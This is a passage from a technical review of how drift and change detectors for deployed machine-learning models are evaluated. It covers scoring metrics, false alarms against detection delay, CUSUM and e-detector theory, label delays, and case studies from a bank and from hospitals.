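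Their F1 score still includes the repeats. If the detector had raised 20 alarms after the shift at 3,000 instead of two, its precision would be 0.91 and its F1 score 0.93, even though it would have found the same shifts and raised the same number of false alarms. Counting only the first correct alarm for each shift prevents this. The example log then has a precision of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.57, regardless of the number of repeats.

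Recall alone is also a poor measure of a detector. GMA, a detector based on a weighted moving average, had a recall of 0.97 to 1.00 for every type of shift that Cerqueira and colleagues tested, but only 5 to 8 percent of its alarms were correct.

F1 reflects both kinds of error but ignores the delay within the window. An alarm one item after the onset counts as much as one 499 items later.

### Scores that combine everything

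The mean time ratio, MTR, is an older attempt to put accuracy and speed into one number:

MTR = MTFA / MTD × (1 − MDR)

MTFA is the mean number of items between consecutive false alarms, MTD is the mean delay of detected shifts, and MDR is the share of shifts that the detector misses. A higher MTR is better. With a window of 500, the false alarms in the example are at 1,200 and 6,700, so MTFA is 5,500 and MTR is 5,500/115 × 2/3 ≈ 32. With a window of 1,000, the alarm at 6,700 is no longer false, which leaves only one false alarm. MTR is then undefined because there is no gap to measure. A detector with very few false alarms may therefore get no score.

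Another fault of MTFA is that it depends on how the false alarms are spaced. If the two false alarms had come at 1,200 and 1,210, MTFA would be 10 instead of 5,500, although the number of false alarms would be the same. Papers also differ in where they start counting. *Time Series Change Point Detection with Gaussian Processes* (2026) starts from the previous false alarm or from a missed shift. In the example, the count restarts at the missed shift at 6,000, so the gap before the false alarm at 6,700 is only 700 items. If the evaluator uses this gap as MTFA, the ratio falls from 32 to 4. Haug and colleagues add that MTR has no fixed scale and can differ greatly between datasets.

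Iovine and colleagues propose a composite score that always lies between 0 and 1:

M1 = TDR × (1 − FAR) × (1 − MTD_norm)

TDR is the detection rate, and FAR is the share of non-repeated alarms that are false. If the detector finds no shifts, M1 is 0. In the example, M1 is 2/3 × 1/2 × 0.77 ≈ 0.26 with a window of 500 and 1 × 3/4 × 0.69 ≈ 0.52 with a window of 1,000.

| Score | Window of 500 | Window of 1,000 |
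|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Mean delay of detected shifts | 115 | 310 |
| Normalised delay | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| False share of non-repeated alarms | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| F1, with repeats counted as correct | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| MTR | 32 | Undefined |
| M1 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

A simple baseline helps to interpret M1. Suppose a program raises an alarm every 500 items, starting at item 250, without looking at the data. With a window of 500, it detects all three shifts, each with a delay of 250, but 17 of its 20 alarms are false. Its M1 is 1 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, so a real detector's score of 0.26 is above this baseline, though not by a huge margin.

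M1 has no gaps in its scale, but detectors that make different kinds of mistakes can get the same score. A detector that finds every shift immediately but raises one false alarm for each gets an M1 of 0.5, and so does one that misses half of the shifts but finds the rest immediately and never raises a false alarm. A hospital and a bank might have good reasons to choose differently between these two. A detector that finds every shift at the last permitted moment gets 0, the same as one that never raises an alarm. Iovine and colleagues also report the three components separately, and an evaluator who has to choose a detector will need them.

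Komorniczak also examines measures that require no window and so avoid an arbitrary cutoff. D1 is the average distance from each alarm to the nearest shift, and D2 is the average distance from each shift to the nearest alarm. In the example, D1 is 606 items, mostly because of the alarm at 1,200, and D2 is 310. A third measure, R, compares the number of alarms with the number of shifts. D1 and D2 ignore whether an alarm comes before or after a shift, so an alarm 180 items before a shift improves D2 as much as one 180 items after it, even if the early alarm was an accident.

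### Trials in novelty research

In studies of how agents react to novelty, researchers score whole trials instead of single alarms. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on a version of the video game Angry Birds. Each trial began with a random number of normal tasks, then switched to tasks with a novelty, such as inverted gravity. Agents that had not been told about the switch had to report the task at which it had happened.

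*NovPhy* uses two measures from DARPA's SAIL-ON programme:

CDT = correctly detected trials / all trials

DD = mean number of novel tasks up to and including the one with the alarm

A trial is correctly detected if the agent raises no alarm before the switch and at least one after it. DD covers only these trials. It counts the task on which the agent raised the alarm, so its best value is 1, and an evaluator has to subtract 1 before comparing it with a delay counted from zero.

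Treated as a single trial, the example log fails because of the alarm at 1,200, so CDT is 0 and DD is undefined despite the correct alarms at 3,180 and 9,050. The rule is harsh, but it suits an agent that changes its whole strategy at the first alarm and can't easily change back.

CDT also depends on how long the normal part of the trial lasts. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on each task, it gets through 20 normal tasks without one in 82 percent of trials, but through 100 tasks in only 37 percent. Studies using these two lengths would report very different CDT scores for the same agent, so the number of normal tasks should be reported with the score. CDT also sets no time limit for detection after the switch, so an agent that notices the novelty on the last task of a trial still passes.

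### Adding the reaction time

All the scores so far stop at the alarm. Suppose the system in the example changes its behaviour at item 3,900, when a retrained model takes over. For the shift at 3,000, the three times are:

- detection delay: 3,180 − 3,000 = 180 items
- reaction time: 3,900 − 3,180 = 720 items
- total latency: 3,900 − 3,000 = 900 items

A detector with no delay would shorten the total by only a fifth. Reaction time runs from the first alarm, even if the staff began to retrain the model only after seeing the repeated alarm at 3,300. Otherwise, a system that ignored its first alarm would appear to react faster.

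Total latency has the advantage of not depending on the detection window. Suppose the system also changes its model at item 7,000, after the alarm at 6,700. With a window of 500, the shift at 6,000 counts as missed, so there is no reaction time to report. With a window of 1,000, the reaction time is 300 items. In both cases the system kept using the old model for 1,000 items after the shift, and this total is what matters to the bank's customers. If the system never changes its behaviour after a shift, the total latency is censored, and the evaluator can treat it like a missed detection.

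A new model may also take over long before it works well. Haug and colleagues therefore define the drift restoration time as the time from the onset until the model's error returns to its earlier average. Their formula compares the error at a single time step with that average, so it needs a batch of items at each step. In the bank's label swap, the error rate rose from 10 to 27 percent, so the model still had a 73 percent chance of getting the next purchase right. If the evaluator checked only that purchase, the model would usually seem to have recovered at once. In a batch of 100 purchases, the evaluator would see about 27 errors instead of 10 and would know that the model had not recovered.

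## Setting the threshold: false alarms against delay

Lowering a detector's threshold shortens its delay but increases its false alarms. Plotting delay against false alarms for every threshold gives a curve, and a published result is usually a single point on it.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) illustrate two threshold settings in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. They generated random numbers whose average rose by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th, which is too little to see in a plot. CUSUM, the detector that adds up evidence for a new regime, found the shift after 60 more observations with a threshold of 2, but would have raised a false alarm at observation 112 with a threshold of 1. *Quickest Change Detection* plots a different detector that took about 500 observations to find a shift of the same size. These results don't show that CUSUM is better, because each plot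 shows one random stream and the two detectors may have had very different false alarm rates. The delay of 60 was also lucky, since CUSUM's average delay at that threshold is around 200.

Two detectors' delays can be compared fairly only at the same false alarm rate. Suppose that, on average, detector A takes 75 purchases to detect the bank's label swap and raises a false alarm every 1,000 purchases, while detector B takes 105 and raises one every 100,000. If A is a CUSUM, raising its threshold to match B's false alarm rate adds about 40 purchases to its delay, for a total of about 115, so A is slower than B.

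If the evaluator doesn't know how many false alarms the operator will accept, it is better to plot the whole curve of delay against false alarm rate, as Jiang and colleagues did for disease outbreaks. Two detectors' curves can cross, so the best detector for a bank that tolerates one false alarm a week may not be the best for a bank that tolerates one a year.

### Average run length and worst-case delay

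The theory of quickest change detection treats this tradeoff as an optimisation problem. The average run length is the expected number of observations before an alarm when no shift ever occurs. Among all detectors whose average run length is at least some number γ, the best one has the shortest delay. If the detector restarts after each alarm, its false alarm rate is 1 divided by the average run length.

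A detector with an average run length of 10,000 will often raise a false alarm sooner. If a false alarm is equally likely at every step, half of runs will have one by about observation 6,900, and 63 percent will have one by observation 10,000.

The average run length can also hide a cluster of early false alarms, as *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) warns. Suppose that, when there is no shift, a detector raises an alarm at the first observation in half of all runs and at observation 20,000 in the rest. Its average run length is about 10,000. It helps to also report the share of shift-free runs with an alarm in the first 1,000 observations.

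The delay depends on when the shift begins and on the data before it. Gary Lorden and Moshe Pollak proposed the two standard ways of defining the worst case, in 1971 and 1985. If T is the time of the first alarm and t₀ is the onset, then:

- Lorden's delay = the largest value, over all onsets and all possible earlier data, of E[max(0, T − t₀) | earlier data]
- Pollak's delay = the largest value, over all onsets, of E[T − t₀ | T ≥ t₀]

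Lorden measures the delay when the data before the shift slow detection as much as possible. For CUSUM, this happens when those data leave the sum at zero, so it has to climb all the way to the threshold after the shift. Pollak averages over the earlier data in runs without a false alarm, so his delay is never longer than Lorden's. Drawing onsets at random, as Cerqueira and colleagues did, gives an average delay that is usually shorter than both.

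In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) compared CUSUM with three other detectors on a shift of half a standard deviation. They used 5,000 simulated streams to set every detector's average run length to 1,000. All four were slowest when the shift came at the first observation. CUSUM was the fastest in that case, but the others were faster than CUSUM when the shift came later. The ranking can therefore depend on where the evaluator puts the shifts, even at equal false alarm rates.

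### How short the delay can be

The shortest possible delay depends on how different the two regimes are. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = Σ f₁(x) ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x))

Here f₀(x) and f₁(x) are the probabilities of an observation x in the old and new regimes. KL is the average evidence for the new regime that one observation provides after the shift. It is zero if the regimes are identical. For large γ, the shortest possible worst-case delay is approximately

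delay ≈ ln γ / KL

CUSUM reaches this limit when both distributions are known. With a threshold of ln γ, its average run length is at least γ. After the shift, its sum rises by KL per observation on average, so it takes about ln γ / KL observations to reach the threshold. CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's definition and approaches the optimum by Pollak's as γ grows.

No other detector can do much better when γ is large. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove this roughly as follows:

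1. Divide the stream into blocks of f observations, where f is slightly less than ln γ / KL.
2. The average wait for a false alarm is at least γ, so there must be a block in which the chance of a false alarm, given none before it, is at most f/γ.
3. Let the shift begin at the start of that block. Data with total evidence L are e^L times as probable in the new regime as in the old one, so the chance of an alarm can grow only by that factor.
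4. A block this short seldom provides evidence of ln γ, so the factor usually stays well below γ. The chance of an alarm within the block therefore remains close to zero.

For a model whose error rate rises from 10 to 20 percent, the calculation is:

KL = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.0444

With γ = 10,000, the delay is 9.21/0.0444, or about 207 labelled cases. The table gives the same approximation for other shifts.

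| Shift | KL | γ = 1,000 | γ = 10,000 | γ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by one standard deviation | 0.5 | 14 | 18 | 23 |
| Mean rises by half a standard deviation | 0.125 | 55 | 74 | 92 |
| Error rate rises from 10% to 27% | 0.115 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Error rate rises from 10% to 20% | 0.0444 | 156 | 207 | 259 |
| Error rate rises from 10% to 12% | 0.0021 | 3,300 | 4,400 | 5,500 |

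Making false alarms much rarer increases the delay only modestly. Suppose the bank handles 10,000 purchases a day and wants to detect a rise in errors from 10 to 20 percent. Going from one false alarm a day to one a month raises γ from 10,000 to 300,000, but the delay grows only from about 207 to 284 purchases. Small shifts take much longer to detect, because the delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the shift's size.

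These figures are first-order approximations, and for small shifts they can be far too high. A threshold of ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ, but the actual run length may be much longer. For the rise from 10 to 12 percent, a threshold of ln 10,000 gives an average run length of about five million cases. If the evaluator lowers the threshold until the average run length is 10,000, the delay falls from roughly 4,000 cases to 1,100. For the rise to 20 percent, the same adjustment reduces the delay to about 110 cases.

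The formula also assumes an abrupt shift. A quarter of the way through the bank's gradual label swap, the error rate is only about 14 percent, and each purchase provides about a thirteenth as much evidence as it will at the end.

### Unknown distributions

The formula requires both distributions, but the bank may know only a single feature of the old distribution, such as its average, and nothing about the new one. Ram and Ramdas extend the limit to such cases by replacing KL with the smallest KL between the new distribution and any distribution the old regime might have had. The delay therefore depends on the possible old distribution that is closest to the new one.

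They also built a detector for values between 0 and 1 whose average rises above a known level m. It reaches this limit as γ grows, and its average run length is at least γ for every γ, not just large ones. If the values are a model's errors, coded as 1 for wrong and 0 for right, the limits in the table still apply, even though the detector doesn't know the new error rate. If m is the highest error rate the bank can tolerate, the detector responds only to harmful shifts.

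The bank still has to know m. If it estimates a 10 percent error rate from 500 cases, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 12 percent. The detector would then report a rise that never happened. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of a point takes 14,400 cases. Ram and Ramdas also assume that observations within a regime are independent, but in real data they often aren't.

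### Why nominal false alarm rates fail

Many monitoring tools run a statistical test every day at the 5 percent level. As with tests on many features, the false alarms add up, and over 30 independent days the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79 percent

The average run length before a false alarm is 20 days. To have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the month, the bank would have to set the false alarm rate of each daily test to about 0.17 percent.

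False alarms tend to cluster when tests use overlapping data. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated runs of 100 observations without a shift. They tested the average of all the data so far after the 20th observation and after each later one, making 81 tests per run at the 5 percent level. The chance of at least one false alarm in a run was 23 percent, compared with 98 percent for 81 independent tests. Both cases averaged about four false alarms per run, but with overlapping data, the runs that had any averaged about 18. An evaluator who counts runs with an alarm will therefore get a much more favourable result than one who counts alarms.

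Positive correlation between observations raises the false alarm rate of a test that assumes independence. If half of the noise carries over from one observation to the next, as it can in Barboza and colleagues' generator, the variance of a large batch's average is three times what it would be if the observations were independent. A test designed to have a 5 percent false alarm rate will then raise a false alarm in about 26 percent of batches.

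Seasonal patterns are worse because they repeat. A detector with only weekday reference data will raise an alarm every Saturday, even if the bank adjusts for the number of tests. To prevent this, the bank has to add Saturdays to the reference data, treat the day of the week as a context that is allowed to vary, or raise the threshold.

Ackerman and colleagues add that a false alarm rate that looks low in a paper can be too high in use. If every alarm forces the operator to retrain a model, one false alarm per 5,000 observations may be more appropriate than the one per 100 that may seem acceptable on a short test stream. They use a change point model, which repeatedly compares the data before and after every point where the change could have begun. Its threshold rises over time to keep the chance of a false alarm at each step constant, given no earlier alarm. For an average run length of 5,000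 observations, that chance has to be 1/5,000, or 0.02 percent. At 5 percent, the detector would raise a false alarm every 20 observations on average.

### Calibrating on streams without a shift

The most direct remedy is to measure false alarms on data like those the detector will encounter, and to set the threshold accordingly:

1. Choose γ from the number of false alarms the staff can handle.
2. Collect data from a period without shifts, keep them in time order, and include complete weekly and seasonal cycles if possible. Set aside a later part for a final check.
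3. Run the detector on the earlier part at many thresholds, restarting it after each alarm. For each threshold, divide the number of observations by the number of alarms to estimate the average run length.
4. Choose the lowest threshold with an average run length of at least γ.
5. Fix this threshold and measure the average run length again on the part set aside. It will often be somewhat shorter, because step 4 favours thresholds that happened to do well.
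6. Run the detector on the streams with shifts, and report its delay at this threshold. Other thresholds give the rest of the curve.

Estimating the average run length between false alarms takes a lot of data. If a detector raises 40 false alarms in 400,000 observations, the estimate is 10,000, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 7,300 to 14,000. Four false alarms in 40,000 observations would give the same estimate, but it would be too uncertain to be of much use. An evaluator with a short record can build longer streams by drawing whole weeks from it at random, which preserves the pattern within each week but not slower changes. A simulator can produce as much data as necessary, but an inaccurate one can lead to the wrong threshold.

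An unrecorded shift in the calibration data would also lead the evaluator to set the threshold too high, because correct alarms would count as false.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops a method for operators who have neither a good simulator nor a long, stable history. The method works like a series of bets and guarantees an average run length without calibration.

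Suppose a model's normal error rate is 10 percent. At every observation, a gambler puts in one new euro and bets that errors have become more common. Each error doubles all the money on the table, and each correct answer reduces it by a ninth. At the normal error rate, this bet is fair:

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

If M is the gambler's money after the latest observation, the update is

new M = (old M + 1) × 2 after an error, or (old M + 1) × 8/9 after a correct answer

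After n observations, the gambler has put in n euros and made only fair bets, so without a shift M is n on average. This holds even if a rule based on the data decides when to stop. If the detector raises an alarm once M reaches γ, then

γ ≤ average M at the alarm ≤ average number of observations before the alarm

An e-detector is any nonnegative quantity M whose average at the moment of stopping, when the environment has not changed, is at most the average number of observations made by then, whatever the stopping rule. If the operator raises an alarm when M first reaches γ, the average run length, meaning the average number of observations before a false alarm, is therefore at least γ. The operator can check M after every observation without losing this guarantee.

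The stakes in this example suit a rise in the error rate to 20 percent. Ram and Ramdas's detector divides each euro among many different stakes, and those that suit the actual new error rate soon earn the most.

Shin and colleagues tested an e-detector on the points by which the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team, won or lost each game from 2010 to 2018. They wanted to detect a rise in the average from −1 or lower to above 1. The team's results varied too much for a simple statistical model, but the detector needed only a limit on the size of a win or loss, which they set at 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the team's first after LeBron James returned. This single alarm on a well-known change illustrates the method but is little evidence of its usual delay.

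Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, give a version for when the old average is also unknown. It too has an average run length of at least γ, and the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/γ. With γ = 10,000, that chance is at most 5 percent for the first 500 observations. This bound rules out the cluster of early false alarms that a guarantee on the average run length alone would allow.

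The delay measurements used γ = 1,000 and a shift after 500 observations. The comparison method, repeated confidence sequences, starts a new estimate of the average at every observation and raises an alarm when the estimates are no longer compatible.

| Size of the shift in standard deviations | ln γ / KL | E-detector | Repeated confidence sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 28.5 |
| 1.5 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 10.9 |
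| 2 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

The guarantee adds more delay than the table shows. If both distributions are known and the threshold gives an average run length of exactly 1,000, CUSUM needs only about 10 observations to find a shift of one standard deviation. The e-detector takes longer partly because it has to learn both averages and partly because its actual run length may be well above 1,000. The last two columns are also not quite comparable, since both methods guarantee a run length of at least 1,000 but their actual run lengths may differ.

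Some operators want to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Saha and Ramdas do this by placing smaller stakes on later bets, but the delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift. For a shift of one standard deviation after 10,000 observations, this adds roughly 18 or more observations to the delay. If the shift comes very early, the detector may never find it, because it has too little data from before the shift to compare against. For a system that will run for years, a long average run length is usually more practical.

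Conformal test martingales apply the same idea to changes in a whole distribution. The detector scores how unusual each new item is and ranks that score among all the scores so far. If the items are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, each rank is equally likely. The detector bets against this, and the value of its bet grows if new items keep ranking as unusual. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes these martingales as a way to detect departures from exchangeability. Shin and colleagues show that the martingales fit into the e-detector framework, so a threshold of γ again guarantees an average run length of at least γ.

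Checking continuously is safe with these methods, but their other assumptions still matter. Weekly cycles violate exchangeability, so a conformal detector can raise alarms about ordinary weekends. The bet on errors doesn't require independent observations, but it does require that the chance of an error, given everything that came before, never exceed 10 percent. If errors come in runs, the chance may be 30 percent just after an error, and the bet is no longer fair. Saha and Ramdas built a version for sequences in which each value depends on the previous one, but the user has to specify this kind of dependence in advance. An e-detector is still worth running on unchanged data to check that its assumptions hold.

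### Tuning on other datasets

Most detectors have other settings besides the threshold, such as the length of a window. Developers often tune these settings on the same data they use to report results. Suppose a developer tries 30 equally good settings, and chance makes the F1 score vary with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best score will be about 0.06 above the true value. Tuning can also fit the settings to one stream's peculiarities, such as regularly spaced shifts.

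Cerqueira and colleagues prevent this by leaving one dataset out:

1. Set aside one of the seven datasets.
2. Try 30 randomly chosen combinations of settings on the other six.
3. Choose the combination with the highest average F1 score across those six.
4. Test the detector with these settings on the dataset that was set aside.
5. Repeat the procedure until each dataset has been the one set aside.

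Most detectors had a higher median F1 score with these settings than with their defaults. Much of STEPD's good performance came from the tuning, while SEED's median did not improve. Page–Hinkley did poorly with both the tuned and default settings, so its defaults were probably not the main problem.

Even with one dataset left out, the chosen settings may suit the four types of injected shift better than other types, because all seven datasets received the same four. To test how well a detector detects unfamiliar shifts, an evaluator could also leave out one type of shift.

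F1 is also a questionable target for tuning, because two detectors tuned for it can have very different false alarm rates. The one with the higher F1 score doesn't necessarily have the shorter delay at the same number of false alarms. It would be better to choose the settings with the shortest delay among those that keep the average run length above γ and reach a minimum detection rate. The evaluator should then recalibrate the threshold on shift-free data from the new stream, since a threshold that gives one false alarm per 10,000 observations on six datasets may give ten on the seventh.

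## When correct answers come late and repairs take time

Most benchmarks supply the correct answer right after each prediction, and the detection delays calculated so far assume this. In practice, a lender finds out months later whether a borrower repays, and a hospital may wait as long to learn whether a diagnosis was right. A detector that monitors errors can't react to errors nobody has discovered, so the wait for correct answers, called the label delay, adds to its detection delay.

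### A 60-day label delay

Suppose a lender's model predicts, for 100 new loans a day, whether the borrower will miss a payment within 60 days. Its error rate suddenly rises from 10 to 20 percent. A CUSUM with an average run length of 10,000 cases needs about 110 labelled cases to detect this, so the detection delay is

label delay + cases needed / cases per day = 60 + 110/100 ≈ 61 days

By then the model has made about 1,220 wrong predictions instead of 610. A detector that needed half as many cases would raise its alarm only half a day sooner. The lender would do better to raise the threshold, since making false alarms ten times rarer delays the alarm by only about 50 cases, or half a day.

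Some shifts end before anyone can detect them this way. If conditions return to normal after 45 days, the alarm comes 16 days too late, and a model retrained on the newest labels would learn from conditions that no longer hold.

In the test, the evaluator has to hold back each label for as long as it would take to arrive in practice. A detection window of 500 loans lasts only five days here, so every alarm based on errors would count as false and every shift as missed. That scoring is right if the lender needs to know within five days. Otherwise the window has to be longer than 60 days.

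Labels also arrive unevenly. The lender may learn of a missed payment after 30 days, but it can't call a loan good until day 60. If the test releases each label as it arrives, the only labels for the newest loans are missed payments, and it looks as if the model failed to detect a rise in bad borrowers. Counting each loan only after the full 60 days avoids this. Loans that the lender refuses never get a label.

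### Predicting errors with a second model

Operators without labels usually monitor the inputs, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that changes in inputs correlate only weakly with losses in performance. Estimating the model's errors is more direct.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, start from a method that Podkopaev and Ramdas published in 2022 for data with labels. That method calculates a lower bound on the model's average error since monitoring began and raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the normal error plus a tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times at once, so the operator can check it after every case. Amoukou and colleagues replace the true errors with predicted ones:

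1. They train an error estimator, a second model that predicts from an input how large the main model's error will be.
2. On other labelled data, they choose one cutoff for a high true error and another for a high estimated error. They try many pairs and keep the one that flags the most high-error cases, provided that fewer than 20 percent of flagged cases actually have low errors.
3. In use, the detector flags every case whose estimated error is above the cutoff, and it tracks the share of cases flagged so far.
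4. It subtracts the share of cases that it flagged wrongly in the labelled data, and a margin for chance. This gives a lower bound on the share of high-error cases.
5. It raises an alarm if this bound exceeds the normal share of high-error cases plus a margin and the tolerance.

The estimator only has to rank most of the large errors above the small ones, even if it predicts the size of each error poorly.

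Suppose 20 percent of the lender's cases normally have high errors. The detector normally flags 18 percent of cases, 15 percent correctly and 3 percent incorrectly. Later it flags 25 percent. Subtracting the 3 percent of incorrect flags and a margin of 4 points gives a lower bound of 18 percent for cases with high errors. This is below the normal 20 percent, so there is no alarm. A more sensitive version compares the bound with the 15 percent of cases that the detector normally flags correctly. With a margin of 1 point and no tolerance, its limit is 16 percent, so a bound of 18 percent raises an alarm.

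Amoukou and colleagues tested the sensitive version on 7,273 artificial shifts in four datasets, including house prices and credit applications. They removed most of one group from the training data, such as cases where one feature was above its median, and gradually brought that group back after training. The error estimators explained only 10 to 26 percent of the variation in errors, but the detector still found 83 percent of harmful shifts, and 11 percent of its alarms were for harmless ones. The 2022 method, applied directly to the estimated errors, found 67 percent of harmful shifts, and 41 percent of its alarms were for harmless ones.

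These figures somewhat overstate how well both methods work. A shift counted as harmful only if the same test raised an alarm when given the true errors, so the score leaves out harm that even the labelled version missed. The two methods also had different sets of harmful shifts, 2,971 for the new one and 1,218 for the other.

A test on US census data was harder. Models trained on one state's data from 2014 predicted incomes in other states and years. The new detector found 48 percent of harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and only 2 percent of its alarms were false. The simpler method found 1 percent of the harmful shifts. Any rise in error counted as harmful, so many of the missed shifts were probably small.

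### Shifts that defeat the error estimator

The estimator uses only inputs, so it can't detect a change that affects only the correct answers. If borrowers with the same inputs as last year's start to default because a local factory has closed, the detector flags the same share of cases as before. It also misses a rise in errors among cases that the estimator rates as easy.

The opposite failure is a false alarm, which can happen when a shift brings in more cases that look difficult but the model handles well. The guarantee on false alarms assumes that the share of such cases doesn't rise above its level in the labelled data. In Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, this assumption held only about half the time, although when it failed, the share often rose by less than one percentage point.

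A long period without a shift also delays detection, because the detector averages over all cases since monitoring began. Suppose it normally flags 18 percent of cases, flags 40 percent after a shift, and raises an alarm when the overall share reaches 25 percent. If the shift comes after 1,000 normal cases, the alarm takes about 470 more cases, compared with about 4,700 if it comes after 10,000. An evaluator who places every shift early in the stream will therefore measure a much shorter delay than a lender would see after a year without one. Restarting the average periodically would help, but each restart is another chance for a false alarm.

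### Watching models disagree

Another family of methods looks for inputs on which models disagree. *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of the main model, the teacher, on the inputs the teacher was trained on. A standard detector, Page–Hinkley, then monitors how often the two disagree. New kinds of input should increase disagreement, because the student was not trained on the teacher's predictions for them.

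The evaluation of STUDD compared ten methods on 19 data streams. After each alarm, the system obtained labels for the latest 500 or 1,000 items and trained a new model on them. The score was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for a model that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On a stream of insect recordings with an abrupt shift, STUDD raised one alarm and scored 0.79, the same as a detector with immediate labels, while a model that was never retrained scored 0.56. On a bicycle-rental stream, STUDD raised no alarms and scored 0.02, while the detector with labels scored 0.31. Overall, STUDD used very few labels, but its average performance rank was the worst of the methods that retrained.

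A method that tested every input feature scored 0.33 on the bicycle stream, but it retrained so often that it used 98 percent of all labels, as many as retraining on a fixed schedule used. Its good score is therefore little evidence that it detected anything. The study has no list of real shifts to check the alarms against, so it measures how useful the alarms were for retraining, not how many were correct.

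The comparison also included label delays of 250 and 500 items. These made little difference on average, but performance dropped clearly when half of the labels were also missing. The lender's delay of 6,000 loans is far longer than either.

A newer method, D3M, needs only one main model. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) give this model a last layer that describes a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. They sample many variants from this range and record the largest share of a batch on which any variant disagrees with the main prediction. They repeat this on normal batches, and the detector raises an alarm if the value for a new batch exceeds, say, 95 percent of the normal values. Monitoring does not require keeping any training data, which is convenient for hospitals with strict privacy rules. They tested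 D3M on tasks that included predicting whether hospital patients would die within 14 days. Like STUDD, D3M uses only inputs once the model is running, so neither would detect the factory closure.

### Adding a few correct answers

Some labels can be bought quickly. A hospital can pay a second radiologist to read an X-ray this afternoon, for example, whereas a lender can't find out today whether a borrower will default next month. When quick labels are available, a small number of them can remove much of the guesswork.

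*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones from another model. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error = (synthetic error on unlabelled cases) + (true error − synthetic error on labelled cases)

Suppose a model's error rate on unlabelled cases is 14 percent when measured against synthetic labels. On the labelled cases, its error rate is 15 percent against the synthetic labels and 20 percent against the true ones. The estimate is then 14 + (20 − 15) = 19 percent. The correction removes the bias even if the synthetic labels are bad, though bad ones make the estimate noisier. Because the true labels are recent, this method can detect a change in the correct answers even when the inputs stay the same.

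The combined method saved a modest amount of time. In an image test with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step, the average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and a method using only the true labels at about step 800, while a method without labels raised none. All three methods used settings that allowed up to a 25 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, which many operators would find too high.

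Monitoring also requires deciding when to buy labels. If labels are bought only when the inputs look unusual, a change in the correct answers alone may never trigger a purchase. Ginart and colleagues instead buy labels more often when the inputs look unusual, but never stop buying them entirely. Across eight data streams, including one in which a growing number of people wear masks in front of a face-recognition system, this gave a better balance between labelling cost and the accuracy of the estimates. Buying labels only after unusual inputs sometimes did considerably worse than buying them on a fixed schedule.

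### Delays at a bank

In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied a system that accepts or refuses transactions at the bank BGL BNP Paribas. Labels typically arrive after 10 days, and a new model then spends 28 days in quality checks before it goes live. Even with a perfect detector, the bank would therefore run an outdated model for 38 days.

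The team rebuilt the bank's model from the bank's instructions, because the real one was too sensitive to share, and replayed 1.1 million transactions from 5.6 years. They compared fixed retraining schedules with various drift detectors, with and without the delays. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The best score fell from 0.5909 without delays to 0.5871 with them. Even this small drop matters, because the team estimates that a difference of 0.01 affects about 3,000 transactions. Ignoring the delays also overstated the benefit of the detectors by up to 40 percent.

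The delays also changed the best method from Page–Hinkley to HDDM-W, a detector that gives recent errors more weight. HDDM-W beat the best fixed schedule with 32 retrainings, while the schedule used 136. That would save considerable work for a bank that has to validate every model, but fixed schedules did best if the bank could retrain no more than seven times.

On the Electricity data, a total delay of 38 days made every form of retraining worse than leaving the original model alone. With a total delay of 10 days, detectors that monitor errors became worthwhile, but only with 12 or more retrainings. In a benchmark without delays, retraining would have looked better in both cases. Anyone choosing a detector should test it with their organisation's actual delays, and preferably with shorter and longer ones too. For the bank, roughly 40 settings were among the best with 28 days of checks. About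 32 of them stayed among the best when that period was doubled, but only about 9 did when it was halved.

### Hospitals

There is less evidence from hospitals. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found that only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. They describe current checks as manual and sporadic, and warn that averages can hide a decline in performance for one group of patients.

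They propose testing first whether the data have changed and then whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful limit. If performance has fallen that far, the hospital identifies the affected patients and collects labels for them. This is an argument rather than a field study. The tests they list compare two fixed samples, so a hospital that repeats them every month also has to control the false alarms that accumulate.

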